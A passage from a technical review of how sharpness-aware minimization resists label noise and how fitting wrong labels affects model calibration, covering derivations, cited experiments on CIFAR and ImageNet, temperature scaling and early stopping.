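This factor grows with $z$, from 1 for examples the model gets badly wrong to $e^C$ for those it fits very well. With $C = 1$, it is about 2.5 for a fitted example ($z = 3$) and 1.03 for an unfitted one ($z = -3$). Early in training, the fitted examples are mostly the correctly labelled ones, so SAM gives them extra weight without any information about which labels are wrong.

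A simplified calculation shows how this delays the point at which wrong labels dominate training. Suppose 70% of the labels are correct, and the model scores a mislabelled example the same as a correctly labelled one of the same true class. If the correct examples have margin $z$, the mislabelled ones have margin $-z$. Under ordinary training, the two groups have equal influence when $0.7\,\sigma(-z) = 0.3\,\sigma(z)$, which gives $z = 0.85$, and the wrong labels dominate beyond that. With SAM and $C = 1$, the balance point moves to $z = 1.43$, so the model learns the correct examples more thoroughly before it starts to fit the mislabelled ones.

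Baek and colleagues tested this on artificial data with 500 training examples and 1,000 input features, one of which carried the signal. With 40% of the labels wrong, the best test accuracy rose steadily as they increased $\rho$, and the correctly labelled examples kept their influence on the gradient for longer.

As $\rho$ grows without limit, every example has equal weight in the update, however well the model fits it. The update is then the average of each input multiplied by its label. With 40% wrong labels, the wrong examples cancel two thirds of the signal from the correct ones. The remaining signal still points in the right direction, and the irrelevant features average out as the data grow, so the update points towards the best possible classifier for these data. Very strong weight decay leads to the same classifier, so in linear models SAM and weight decay have much the same effect.

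Unlike per-example SAM, whole-batch SAM uses one perturbation for all the examples. This perturbation shifts poorly fitted examples more than well-fitted ones, so after the first few steps whole-batch SAM no longer reliably favours the correct labels.

### In a deep network, the Jacobian term matters

The same reweighting occurs in deep networks. In an 18-layer residual network (ResNet-18) trained on CIFAR-10 with 30% wrong labels, SAM enlarged the logit term more for correctly labelled examples than for mislabelled ones. Baek and colleagues then checked whether this was the cause by perturbing only one of the two terms at a time:

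$$\text{logit only:}\quad t\,\sigma\bigl(-t f(w+\hat\epsilon_i)\bigr)\,\nabla_w f(w) \qquad\quad \text{Jacobian only:}\quad t\,\sigma\bigl(-t f(w)\bigr)\,\nabla_w f(w+\hat\epsilon_i)$$

| Training method | Best test accuracy |
|---|---|
| SGD | 52.5% |
| SAM on the logit term only | 54.1% |
| SAM on the Jacobian term only | 69.2% |
| Full 1-SAM | 69.5% |
| SGD with a penalty on last-layer weights and activations | 60.8% |

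Perturbing the Jacobian term alone recovered nearly all of the gain, while perturbing the logit term alone recovered less than two points. The same held in two-layer networks, with and without rectifiers. This contradicts an earlier analysis by other researchers, which attributed SAM's resistance to noise in neural networks to the logit term.

Baek and colleagues chose $\rho = 0.01$ because it was best for full SAM, so logit-only SAM might do better with a larger perturbation. The experiment therefore shows only that the reweighting contributes little at the perturbation size people use.

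An SGD accuracy of 52.5% is also low for CIFAR-10, even with 30% noise. They used no data augmentation or learning-rate schedule, and they replaced batch normalisation with layer normalisation because 1-SAM processes examples one at a time. In this set-up, SAM beat SGD by 8 points even when every label was correct, so part of the 17-point gain is not specific to label noise. Their comparison is good evidence about which term matters, but the 17-point gain is a poor estimate of how much SAM would help a well-tuned network.

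### From the Jacobian term to a penalty

Baek and colleagues analysed the effect of perturbing the Jacobian term in the simplest network where that term depends on the weights. The network multiplies the input $x$ by a matrix $W$ to get activations $h = Wx$, then multiplies these by last-layer weights $v$ to get the output $f = v \cdot h$.

The gradient of $f$ is $v x^\top$ for the matrix and $h$ for the last layer. Its overall length is $J = \sqrt{\|h\|^2 + \|x\|^2\|v\|^2}$. The uphill step for an example with label $t$ therefore changes the weights to

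$$v - \frac{\rho t}{J}\,h \qquad\text{and}\qquad W - \frac{\rho t}{J}\,v x^\top$$

Now compute the Jacobian term at these new weights and multiply it by the unperturbed logit term. Because $t^2 = 1$, the updates become

$$\text{for } W:\;\; \sigma(-tf)\Bigl(t v - \frac{\rho}{J}\,h\Bigr)x^\top \qquad\quad \text{for } v:\;\; \sigma(-tf)\Bigl(t h - \frac{\rho\|x\|^2}{J}\,v\Bigr)$$

The terms with $tv$ and $th$ are the ordinary gradient step. The extra terms shrink the activations and the last-layer weights, because $h x^\top$ is the gradient of $\tfrac12\|h\|^2$ with respect to $W$ and $v$ is the gradient of $\tfrac12\|v\|^2$. Both extra terms contain the factor $\sigma(-tf)$, which is larger for badly fitted examples, so these examples cause the most shrinking. Mislabelled examples are usually badly fitted.

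In ResNet-18, SAM also substantially reduced the norms of the last activations and last-layer weights. Baek and colleagues then trained with SGD instead of SAM, adding a direct penalty on both norms. Best accuracy rose from 52.5% with plain SGD to 60.8%, closing about half the gap to SAM.

"Why is SAM Robust to Label Noise?" suggests that penalising large weights and activations helps because it keeps the logits small. If no two logits in a ten-class network differ by more than 3, the loss on any example lies between 0.37 and 5.2. If they can differ by 10, it can fall to 0.0004 or rise to 12. With the tighter limit, a correctly labelled example still contributes to the gradient after the network classifies it correctly, and mislabelled examples can't dominate the gradient as easily. SAM and Jacobian-only SAM both kept the loss of correct examples higher, relative to that of mislabelled ones,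 than SGD did at the same stage of learning. On this view, SAM makes deep networks favour correct examples as a side effect of keeping their outputs small. Small logits also limit confidence, which matters for calibration.

Half of the gain remains unexplained. The derivation covers a two-layer network without rectifiers, and SAM's effect on the earlier layers of a deep network is more complicated. The penalty also captures little of SAM's benefit with clean labels, where it added about 1 point, compared with 8 for SAM.

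### Do wrong labels pull less?

In the linear model, SAM makes the gradient of every example larger, including the mislabelled ones, yet the model fits wrong labels more slowly. Luong, Nguyen and Tran (2026) explain why in *Understanding SAM's Robustness to Noisy Labels through Gradient Down-weighting* by analysing one weight at a time.

Two examples from the same class with the same value of some feature pull that feature's weight in opposite directions if one is labelled correctly and the other is not. If the model gives both a score of −1, which is right for their true class, the correctly labelled example pulls with a strength of 0.27 and the mislabelled one with a strength of 0.73, so the net pull towards the wrong label is 0.46. SAM with $C = 1$ increases the two pulls to 0.50 and 0.88 but reduces the net pull to 0.38, or 82% of its former size. Luong and colleagues prove that the net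 pull always shrinks without changing direction when the two inputs have equal length and similar scores on the correct side.

This is the reweighting from the linear analysis by Baek and colleagues, described for a single weight. The two accounts agree about linear models, but they conflict if the lemma is meant to explain deep networks, because in a linear model the whole effect comes from the logit term, which contributed almost nothing in ResNet-18.

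Luong and colleagues compared complete gradients in deep networks, so their results don't depend on which term is responsible. With half the CIFAR-10 labels wrong, SAM reduced 35% to 45% of the gradient's elements relative to SGD throughout training, in three architectures. Those elements pointed increasingly in the same direction as the gradient from the mislabelled examples alone, with a cosine similarity of up to about 0.7. That similarity is weaker evidence than it looks, because the mislabelled examples supply most of the gradient late in training anyway.

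They also replaced the elements that SAM had reduced with their SGD values and kept SAM's values everywhere else. By the last epoch, this variant had fitted nearly 80% of the wrong labels, compared with about 30% for SAM, while its accuracy on correctly labelled training examples was similar. Because the variant undoes SAM's reductions but keeps its increases, it also takes larger steps, which may explain some of the faster memorisation.

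Strengthening the effect gives better evidence. SANER multiplies the gradient elements that SAM reduces by a further factor, usually 0.5, and needs no extra gradient computations. Shrinking these elements more slowed the fitting of wrong labels, and enlarging them sped it up. On CIFAR-100 with half of the labels randomly wrong, best-epoch accuracy was 66.3% for SANER and 61.2% for SAM. With clean labels the two were about equal. Shrinking these elements therefore slows memorisation, whatever causes SAM to reduce them.

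SAM does not always slow the fitting of wrong labels. When Luong and colleagues widened ResNet-18 and trained it on CIFAR-100 with 50% label noise, SAM fitted the wrong labels as fast as SGD did.

### A theory of the final solution

In the accounts so far, SAM delays the network's memorisation of its wrong labels. *Why Does Sharpness-Aware Minimization Generalize Better Than SGD?* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) proves a result about networks that have already fitted their wrong labels.

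In their model, an input consists of several patches. One patch contains a signal vector $\mu$ whose sign gives the true class, and the others contain a random vector $\xi$ unrelated to the class. Each training label is flipped with a small probability $p$. A two-layer convolutional ReLU network can fit an example by learning the signal or by memorising its random vector. To fit a flipped label it has to memorise, because the signal points to the other class.

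Chen and colleagues train until the loss is close to zero. They measure test error against labels with the same rate of flips, so no classifier can do better than $p$. For SGD, the outcome depends on the number of training examples $n$, the dimension $d$ of each patch, the number of patches $P$ and the noise level $\sigma_p$:

- If $n\|\mu\|^4$ is at least a certain constant times $dP^4\sigma_p^4$, the test error gets as close to $p$ as desired.
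- If it is at most a smaller constant times $dP^4\sigma_p^4$, the test error is at least $p + 0.1$.

In a space with 16 times as many dimensions, SGD therefore needs a signal twice as strong. If training starts with SAM and finishes with SGD, the error gets close to $p$, and the signal strength this requires hardly depends on the dimension. The network still ends up fitting the flipped labels, but this overfitting is benign, unlike the harmful overfitting after SGD alone.

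SAM resists label noise by deactivating rectified neurons that are memorising the random part of individual training examples. Suppose a neuron responds to one example's random vector with a value of 0.5, and strengthening that response would lower the loss. SAM's uphill step weakens the response, and in high dimensions even a small step is enough to push it below zero. The rectifier then outputs zero, the gradient for that random vector vanishes, and the neuron stops memorising it, while the network keeps learning the signal.

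This fits well with the intervention on ResNet-18. Whether a neuron is on or off is part of the Jacobian term, so Jacobian-only SAM would preserve Chen and colleagues' mechanism. The proof also does not address how flat the final solution is. Chen and colleagues argue that Hessian-based explanations are insufficient for rectifier networks, because a tiny change in the weights can switch neurons on or off and change the gradient abruptly.

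Their result need not contradict the fall in test accuracy that Baek and colleagues saw after the peak on CIFAR-10, because the conditions are very different. The theorem needs a low flip rate and a dimension at least of the order of $n^2$, whereas the CIFAR-10 run had 30% wrong labels and tens of thousands of training images. On Flowers102, a small dataset of flower photographs, Baek and colleagues found that neither SAM nor SGD lost test accuracy as the networks fitted 20% wrong labels.

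Chen and colleagues' experiments support the mechanism only indirectly. Their main simulations used 20 training examples and no flipped labels. On CIFAR-10 they added noise to the pixels, not the labels, and SAM's advantage was 0.5 to 1 point with or without the added noise. They also trained a 50-layer network on ImageNet, switching from SGD to SAM at different points. With the best perturbation size, switching after 10% of training gave 77.1% accuracy and switching after 90% gave 76.6%, compared with 76.4% for SGD throughout. Switching earlier helped more, as the theory predicts, but the differences are small, and with a larger perturbation SAM gave no gain at any starting point.

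### Patterned and real-world noise

Most of these experiments use random label errors, which suit SAM's mechanism. When errors are spread over all the other classes, the correct label remains by far the most common one for each kind of image, even at high noise rates. A model that learns the majority label first therefore learns the correct label before it fits the errors.

Asymmetric noise can remove that majority. In one of Luong and colleagues' CIFAR-10 settings, half of the trucks are labelled "automobile", half of the birds "airplane", half of the deer "horse" and half of the cats "dog". The labels then don't determine which of the two names for a cat is right. A network that classified the other six classes perfectly and guessed between the two names for these four would score 80%. SAM scored 81.9%, compared with 88.8% when half of the labels were wrong at random. On CIFAR-100, where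 this kind of noise affects every class, SAM scored only 39.1%, compared with 61.2% for random noise. At a 25% noise rate, where correct labels are still in the majority, SAM did slightly better with asymmetric noise than with random noise on both datasets.

Label errors that depend on the image should be harder for SAM than random ones, because they follow the image's features and the network can learn them early along with the correct labels. With instance-dependent noise at a rate of 50%, SAM scored 87.3% on CIFAR-10 and 58.7% on CIFAR-100, slightly less than with random noise. On labels from human annotators, it scored 86.3% and 62.7%.

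These scores don't show how much SAM helps, because Luong and colleagues compare SAM only with SANER in these settings, not with SGD. Their one comparison with SGD on naturally occurring errors uses Mini-WebVision, which has 50 classes of images collected from the web, and tests on clean ImageNet photographs. ResNet-18 reached 65.0% accuracy with SGD, 67.5% with SAM and 70.8% with SANER. SAM's gain of 2.5 points is similar to its gains of 1.8 to 2.8 points on CIFAR-100 with random noise, across four other architectures. It is larger than the roughly 1 point that SAM added on clean CIFAR data, but without a correctly labelled version of the web images, we can't tell how much of it comes from resisting wrong labels.

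## Why are models that have fitted wrong labels overconfident?

When a network fits a wrong label by minimising cross-entropy, its confidence in the wrong class approaches 1, just as its confidence in the right class does for correctly labelled examples. Whether the network is overconfident on new data depends on how often it repeats the wrong labels there and on whether its predictions are scored against clean or noisy labels.

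### The margin keeps growing

Take two classes and let $z$ be an example's margin, measured against its training label. The probability that the network gives to that label is $1/(1+e^{-z})$, and the loss is

$$\ell(z) = \ln(1+e^{-z})$$

A network can keep lowering its loss after it has classified an example as labelled. The slope of the loss with respect to the margin $z$ is $-1/(1+e^{z})$, which never reaches zero, so training keeps increasing the margin. The margin is computed from the training label, so a photograph of a cat mislabelled as a dog ends up with the same high probability for "dog" as a photograph of a real dog.

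The margin grows slowly during training. For a linear model with a single training example of length 1, the margin $z$ after training time $t$ (the learning rate times the number of steps) satisfies $z + e^{z} = t + 1$. Confidence reaches 0.99 at $t \approx 103$ and 0.999 at $t \approx 1{,}005$. How overconfident a network becomes therefore depends partly on its training time.

Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) analyze this problem for logistic regression in *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*. Their labels are drawn at random from a true probability for each input, so some go against the more likely class. With at least as many features as examples, a linear classifier can fit every label, including these. The weights then grow without limit while their direction converges. At convergence the loss on new data is infinite, and the average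 squared gap between predicted and true probabilities does not shrink to zero, even in cases where accuracy is close to the best possible. Stopping gradient descent at the right time avoids both problems, because the predicted probabilities then approach the true ones as the data grow. The theorem shows that a good stopping time exists but not how to find it, since it depends on the unknown true weights.

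Training can still push a network toward certainty when the noise rates are known. Forward correction converts the network's probabilities into probabilities for the noisy labels before computing the loss. With two classes, 20% random flips and probability $p$ on the recorded label, the corrected loss is $-\ln(0.2 + 0.6p)$. For a single example, this is still lowest at $p = 1$, even if the label is wrong. *Deconstructing the Failure of Ideal Noise Correction* (Feng, Zhi et al., 2026) tested the method with the exact noise rates. Accuracy peaked early, then fell to the level of uncorrected training. The paper also analyses an idealised network that has memorised one noisy label for every possible input. With or without the correction, its confidence is 1 everywhere, so its ECE equals its error rate.

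Concern about overconfident networks dates largely from 2017 experiments by Guo and colleagues, who did not deliberately add label noise. Late in training, the test loss of their 110-layer network rose while its test error fell from 29% to 27%, so its probabilities were getting worse even as its classifications improved. Deeper and wider networks had higher ECE, and more weight decay kept improving calibration well past the setting that gave the best accuracy. Guo and colleagues did not claim causation, but the weight-decay result is what would be expected from the margin argument, since large margins need large weights.

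### A worked case with 20% wrong labels

Suppose two equally common classes are well separated, and 20% of the training labels are flipped at random. One network fits every label, has a confidence of 0.99 on all inputs, and predicts the label of the nearest training example, as in tempered overfitting. It matches 80% of clean test labels and 68% of test labels with the same noise. A second network fits every label with the same confidence but does not repeat the errors on new inputs, as in benign overfitting, so it matches 100% of the clean labels and 80% of the noisy ones. Training of a third network stops before it fits the wrong labels, and it gives the right class a probability of 0.80, the share of similar training examples that carry that label.

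| Network | Confidence | Accuracy, clean labels | Confidence minus accuracy | Accuracy, noisy labels | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the nearest label | 0.99 | 0.80 | +0.19 | 0.68 | +0.31 |
| Fits wrong labels benignly | 0.99 | 1.00 | −0.01 | 0.80 | +0.19 |
| Stops before fitting them | 0.80 | 1.00 | −0.20 | 0.80 | 0 |

Each network gives all its predictions the same confidence, so its ECE is the difference between that confidence and its accuracy. The benign network is almost perfectly calibrated on clean labels but badly overconfident on noisy ones, while the early-stopped network is perfectly calibrated on noisy labels but badly underconfident on clean ones. A calibration score on noisy data therefore means little unless we specify which labels count as true.

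Clean labels are the obvious choice for calibration if the flips are clerical mistakes. But if two in ten doctors really would read a scan differently, a good probability should reflect that disagreement. Dogah (2026) studies this second situation in *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough*. In all nine configurations tested, calibrating on one "correct" label per example gave worse probabilities than calibrating on the spread of human answers. Brier scores, which measure the squared distance between predicted probabilities and labels, differed by 0.002 to 0.134.

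### Confidence before and after the network fits the noise

The third row of the table describes a stage that most networks pass through. Before a network can single out individual mislabelled examples, it learns what groups of similar examples have in common. If 80% of a group has one label and 20% the other, and the network gives the first label probability $p$, the average loss is $-0.8\ln p - 0.2\ln(1-p)$, which is lowest at $p = 0.8$. Feng and colleagues prove more generally that a network that ideally fits the whole population, rather than a finite sample, reproduces the probabilities of the noisy labels, so it is usually right but underconfident.

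When an 18-layer residual network is trained on CIFAR-100 with 20% or 40% of the labels randomly wrong, its confidence stays well below its accuracy until it begins to fit the errors, and the gap is larger at the higher noise rate. Its confidence then rises. By the end of ordinary training, confidence is too high on the mislabelled training images, still too low on the correctly labelled ones, and roughly right on test images. The tendency to become overconfident after fitting wrong labels therefore takes time to show, and a network can look well calibrated because training stopped while it was moving from underconfident to overconfident. *Post-Hoc Reversal* (2024) reports a related trend in which the temperature that best corrects a model on held-out data increases with the number of epochs, which means that the model's logits grow faster than its accuracy justifies.

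This helps to explain a result that seems to contradict the account. In *To Smooth or Not*, Wei, Liu and colleagues (2022) report that label noise makes models less confident. They demonstrate this on points in a plane, with one class in an inner ring, the other in an outer ring, and 40% of the labels flipped. Points with conflicting labels lie close together, so a smooth network probably can't fit each label separately and instead predicts close to the average label, with a confidence of about 0.6. This is the stage before memorisation, and on such data a network may never get past it.

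Whether wrong labels raise or lower confidence also depends on how confidence is defined. Wei and colleagues subtract the probability of the other class from that of the target class, so a network that gives the other class a probability of 0.99 scores −0.98. With the true class as the target, this measure averages 0.59 for the network in the first row of the table, although the network's confidence in the usual sense is 0.99 on every input.

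Wei and colleagues conclude that adding label smoothing to heavy label noise pushes a network further towards underconfidence. Label smoothing replaces a label's probability of 1 with a slightly lower one and spreads the rest over all classes. Flipping 20% of two-class labels produces average targets of 0.8 and 0.2, the same as smoothing at a rate of 0.4. Smoothing at a negative rate cancels the effect of the noise on average. On CIFAR-10 with 60% noise, accuracy was 75.3% with ordinary labels, 73.2% at a smoothing rate of 0.8 and 77.4% at a rate of −6.

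Carrell, Mallinar and colleagues (2022) connect the two stages in *The Calibration Generalization Gap*. They split calibration error on test data into the error on the training set and the difference between the two:

$$\mathrm{ECE}_{\text{test}} \le \mathrm{ECE}_{\text{train}} + \bigl|\mathrm{ECE}_{\text{test}} - \mathrm{ECE}_{\text{train}}\bigr|$$

Experiments support two claims. Networks trained with cross-entropy stay close to calibrated on their own training set throughout training, and the difference in calibration between training and test data is at most the difference in error rate. In one run, a small vision transformer learned to tell cars from trucks from 10,000 synthetic images. For about the first 1,000 batches, its expected calibration error (ECE) was below 0.05 on both sets, although its test error was above 20%. It then became overconfident, with most predictions at 0.9 or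 above, and by batch 4,032 its test ECE was close to its test error. When the same kind of model saw fresh images in every epoch, so it had nothing to memorise, its test ECE stayed at or below about 0.05.

The images had no deliberately wrong labels, but the claims extend naturally to wrong labels. A model is calibrated on the training set when its confidence matches how often it agrees with the training labels. If 20% of those labels are wrong, this implies a confidence of about 0.8 before memorisation and about 1 after it. Fitting the wrong labels also widens the gap between training and test error, which allows a large calibration error. In the worked case, the network that copies the nearest label has an error rate of 0.32 on noisy test labels and an ECE of 0.31. Carrell and colleagues present their claims as regularities that hold in natural settings, not as laws. The second claim also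 gives only an upper limit, so a large gap in error rate doesn't by itself prove poor calibration.

Methods designed for noisy labels can still produce overconfident models. DivideMix uses the loss to sort training examples into probably correct and probably mislabelled ones, then treats the mislabelled ones as unlabelled. On CIFAR-10 with 50% random noise, its final confidence was still much higher than its accuracy, as Zong, Wang and colleagues (2024) show in *Dirichlet-Based Prediction Calibration for Learning with Noisy Labels*. They attribute this to the softmax function, which depends only on the differences between logits. Logits of 0, 2, 0, 0 and of −2, 0, −2, −2 both give the second class a probability of 0.71, although the second set contains no positive evidence for any class. Adding 1 to each exponential changes these probabilities to 0.58 and 0.37. Their full method, which also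 changes the loss, reduced ECE substantially. But softmax has this property in well-calibrated networks too, so it can't be the whole cause. The growing margin better explains why the models are overconfident rather than underconfident.

### Overconfidence without memorisation

A model can be overconfident without fitting all its labels. Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) prove this in *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence* for logistic regression on data generated by a logistic model, with far more examples than weights. The model cannot memorise the labels, but it is still overconfident at every confidence level above 0.5. The overconfidence is roughly proportional to $d/n$, the number of weights divided by the number of examples, so doubling the data roughly halves it.

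The cause is ordinary estimation error. Let $w^*$ be the true weights, $\hat w$ the learned ones, $\theta$ the angle between them and $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$. If the inputs are standard Gaussian and the model gives a probability of $p$, the true probability is

$$\mathbb{E}_Z\!\left[\sigma\!\left(\frac{\|w^*\|}{\|\hat w\|}\cos\theta\;\sigma^{-1}(p) + \sin\theta\,\|w^*\|\,Z\right)\right]$$

where $Z$ is a standard normal variable. Suppose the true weights have length 2, the learned ones are 10% longer, and $\cos\theta$ is 0.95. When the model gives 0.90, the true probability is about 0.85. Part of the loss comes from the extra length, and part from the features that the model weighs wrongly, which act as noise and pull the true probability towards one half.

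The result holds for training without regularisation when $d$ and $n$ grow in proportion. If $d$ stays fixed while $n$ grows, classical statistics implies that overconfidence and underconfidence are about equally common. Bai and colleagues also construct a different output function under which the trained classifier is underconfident over part of the range. Still, the theorem is a reason not to treat overconfidence as a sign that a network has memorised wrong labels, since limited data are enough to cause some of it.

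### What temperature scaling can repair

Temperature scaling can undo the excess growth of the margin without changing any prediction. In the worked case, a confidence of 0.99 corresponds to a logit difference of 4.6. For the network that copies the nearest label, dividing the logits by a temperature of 3.3 reduces the difference to 1.39 and the confidence to 0.80, which matches the network's accuracy on clean labels.

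After temperature scaling, the network gives every input a confidence of 0.80, including the fifth of inputs on which it is wrong, so a user still can't tell which predictions to distrust. ECE doesn't measure this problem. Scaling lowers the average cross-entropy on clean test labels from 0.93 to 0.50, but no temperature can remove the remaining 0.50, which comes from the wrong predictions.

Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues turn this split into a general rule, described below. The temperature comes from held-out data, which is likely to contain wrong labels if the training set does.

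### When the held-out labels are wrong too

With 20% of the held-out labels flipped, the network that copies the nearest label appears to be right 68% of the time. Temperature scaling then raises the temperature to 6.1 and lowers the confidence to 0.68, although the accuracy on clean labels is 0.80. The error is larger for the benign network, where scaling lowers a confidence of 0.99, which was almost exactly right, to 0.80.

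Penso (2025) analyses the problem in the thesis *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems*. Wrong labels leave the confidence in each bin unchanged and alter only the measured accuracy. If random errors affect a share $\epsilon$ of the labels and there are $k$ classes, a bin with true accuracy $A$ has a measured accuracy of about

$$\tilde A = (1-\epsilon)A + \frac{\epsilon}{k-1}(1-A)$$

The last term covers wrong predictions that happen to match a wrong label. Solving for $A$ gives a corrected accuracy:

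$$\hat A = \frac{\tilde A - \epsilon/(k-1)}{1-\epsilon-\epsilon/(k-1)}$$

With two classes, $\epsilon = 0.2$ and a measured accuracy of 0.74, the corrected accuracy is 0.90. Penso chooses the temperature that brings confidence closest to these corrected accuracies. The method requires the average noise rate but not knowledge of which labels are wrong. A version for patterned errors uses the full table of confusion rates.

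Penso tested it on medical images with networks trained on clean labels and a held-out set that had 20% random label errors. The table gives ECE in percent for a 50-layer residual network.

| Images | Before scaling | Scaling on noisy labels | Noise-corrected scaling | Scaling on clean labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 4.5 | 11.8 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Skin lesions | 1.7 | 16.5 | 1.4 | 0.6 |
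| Colon tissue | 11.5 | 12.9 | 2.5 | 2.3 |

Standard temperature scaling on noisy labels was worse than no scaling on all three datasets. With the correction, scaling on noisy labels did almost as well as scaling on clean labels on two of them.

The results were more mixed when the training labels were also noisy and the method had to estimate the confusion rates. With 20% noise on the colon images, ECE was 2.6% with the correction and 12.5% without it. On the skin lesions, the correction reduced ECE from 12.3% to 5.4%, but the network's ECE was 3.5% with no calibration at all. On the chest X-rays with 5% noise, ECE was 12.9% with the correction and 5.7% with standard scaling, although the correction would have reached 4.3% with the true confusion rates. More than 60% of those X-rays belong to a single class, and Penso knows of no method that estimates confusion rates reliably on such unbalanced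 data.

*How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) trains classifiers on corrupted labels and fits their temperatures on held-out data from the same corrupted file. Classifiers trained on clean labels were overconfident by 6.6 points on average, while those trained at noise rates of 10%, 20% and 40% were underconfident by 4.6, 12.3 and 24.3 points. At 10% noise the expected calibration error (ECE) was 6.4%, close to the clean value of 7.0%, so ECE alone would not reveal the switch from overconfidence to underconfidence. Each noisy setting had only one run, and the experiment does not separate the effect of the noisy training labels from that of the fitted temperature. Both push towards underconfidence as long as the network has not memorised the wrong labels.

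### Stop for accuracy, calibrate afterwards

Early stopping on validation loss limits memorisation, but it mixes two goals. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Early Stopping*, divide the loss into calibration error, which the best possible rescaling of the probabilities would remove, and refinement error, which would remain:

$$\text{refinement error} = \min_g \mathrm{Risk}(g \circ f), \qquad \text{calibration error} = \mathrm{Risk}(f) - \min_g \mathrm{Risk}(g \circ f)$$

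Here $f$ is the model, $g$ is any function that remaps its probabilities, and Risk is the expected loss on new data. In the worked case, the network that copies the nearest label has a loss of 0.93 on clean labels, which is the sum of a refinement error of 0.50 and a calibration error of 0.43.

Calibration error and refinement error usually reach their lowest points at different epochs. A simple example with two Gaussian classes and a linear classifier shows why this can happen. Accuracy depends only on the direction of the weights, while calibration also depends on their length. If the direction allows 84% accuracy, the classifier is calibrated at a length of 2, measured relative to the spread of the data. At a length of 4 it has the same accuracy but is overconfident, and a temperature of 2 corrects this completely. Stopping training when the total loss is lowest therefore gives up some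 refinement to avoid a calibration error that temperature scaling could have removed later.

Berta and colleagues recommend computing the validation loss after temperature scaling at every epoch, choosing the epoch with the lowest loss, and scaling that model at the end. On three image datasets, with ten runs of each network, this gave a lower test loss than stopping on the ordinary validation loss and then scaling. It also helped on most of the larger tabular datasets, though the results were noisier on small ones. *Post-Hoc Reversal* supports the same approach for noisy data. Choosing a model after weight averaging, ensembling and temperature scaling, rather than before, often more than doubled the improvement from these steps, except in some clean cases.

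The recommendation matters most for models trained on the same examples many times. Berta and colleagues note that large models trained in a single pass over their data are often well calibrated, but that fine-tuning for several epochs tends to undo this.

Wrong validation labels do less harm to the choice of epoch than to the choice of temperature. In the worked case, the loss at the best temperature on clean labels is 0 for the benign network and 0.50 for the one that copies the nearest label. On noisy labels the losses are 0.50 and 0.63, so the benign network still has the lower loss, but the difference is only about a quarter as large. Noisy labels can therefore be used to choose the model if the validation set is large enough to detect the smaller difference. Choosing the temperature requires either Penso's correction with a trustworthy noise rate or a small set of labels that someone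 has checked.

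## Are flatter models better calibrated?

Networks trained with SAM are usually better calibrated than those trained with SGD, but a flat network isn't necessarily well calibrated. With cross-entropy, a network can become flatter just by making more confident predictions, even as its calibration on new data gets worse.

### Certainty looks like flatness

In a two-class model with a single weight $w$, a training example whose input is 1 has margin $w$. The curvature is $p(1-p)$, as before, where $p$ is the probability the model gives the training label. It is 0.105 at a margin of 2 and 0.00005 at a margin of 10.

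Now suppose that the model gives every new input the same confidence as this example and is right on 88% of them. Multiplying the weight by five changes none of its predictions, but it changes almost everything else:

| | $w = 2$ | $w = 10$ |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.88 | 0.99995 |
| Curvature $p(1-p)$ | 0.105 | 0.00005 |
| Relative flatness | 0.42 | 0.005 |
| Fisher–Rao norm, squared, on the training label | 0.057 | 0.0000002 |
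| ECE on new data | about 0 | 0.12 |

The second model is flatter by every measure and much worse calibrated. Relative flatness and the Fisher–Rao norm don't help here, because this change alters the predicted probabilities.

A network that predicts wrong labels with near certainty can be flat for the same reason. So when the flattest networks in a study are the worst calibrated, the first thing to check is whether they are also the most confident.

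### SAM lowers calibration error on clean data

The best evidence for flatness-seeking training comes from ImageNet. Tan and colleagues compared training with and without SAM for a 50-layer residual network and two vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. They used a fifth of the validation images to choose the stopping epoch and the temperature, and tested on the rest. All figures are percentages.

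| Network | Training | Accuracy | ECE | ECE after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | SGD | 76.97 | 3.39 | 1.80 |
| ResNet-50 | SAM | 77.32 | 1.52 | 1.54 |
| ViT-S/32 | AdamW | 65.03 | 9.11 | 2.63 |
| ViT-S/32 | SAM | 69.21 | 3.04 | 1.18 |
| ViT-S/16 | AdamW | 71.35 | 9.72 | 3.66 |
| ViT-S/16 | SAM | 75.42 | 1.76 | 1.66 |

SAM more than halved the calibration error of the residual network and cut that of ViT-S/16 by more than 80%.

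Temperature scaling removes most of this advantage. The gap between the two training methods shrinks from 1.87 points to 0.26 for the residual network, and from 7.96 to 2.00 for ViT-S/16. Someone with clean held-out labels could therefore get nearly all of the benefit on the residual network without SAM's second gradient computation. On the transformers, SAM is still noticeably better calibrated after scaling. Scaling barely changes the SAM-trained ResNet-50 and ViT-S/16, which suggests that their average confidence was already about right.

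The gains were also large on corrupted images. Tan and colleagues tested three of the corruption types in ImageNet-C: motion blur, defocus blur and impulse noise. On impulse noise, training with SAM instead of SGD reduced the residual network's ECE from 17.3% to 6.9%. On motion blur, training with SAM instead of AdamW reduced the ECE of ViT-S/16 from 14.1% to 2.9%. Accuracy rose by about 0.5 to 3 points for the residual network and 4 to 6 points for ViT-S/16.

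On the CIFAR datasets, the learning rate and weight decay were tuned for SGD and reused for SAM, which if anything favours SGD. A wide residual network on CIFAR-10 had an ECE of 2.36% with ordinary training and 0.86% with SAM. Focal loss, which gives less weight to examples that the network already classifies confidently, reached 1.16%. Ensembles are a strong alternative to SAM. In a smaller network, ECE was 5.8% for a single SGD model, 3.2% for a single SAM model, 1.8% for five SGD models with averaged predictions and 1.1% for five SAM models combined.

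These experiments show what SAM does to calibration. They don't show that flatness is the reason.

### Does SAM work by raising entropy?

Tan and colleagues explain the benefit through entropy, which is high when a model is unsure and zero when it is certain. Their argument starts with SAM's uphill step. Let $p$ be the probability of the training label at the current weights and $\tilde p$ the probability after a step of length $\rho$ uphill on that example's loss $\ell$. Their first lemma is

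$$\tilde p \;\le\; e^{-\rho\|\nabla \ell\|/2}\;p$$

In the proof, moving a distance $\rho$ along the gradient raises the loss by $\rho\|\nabla\ell\|$ to first order. The lemma assumes that all eigenvalues of the Hessian along this path are at least $-\|\nabla\ell\|/\rho$, so negative curvature can cancel at most half of that rise. The loss is $-\ln p$, so the probability $p$ falls as the loss rises.

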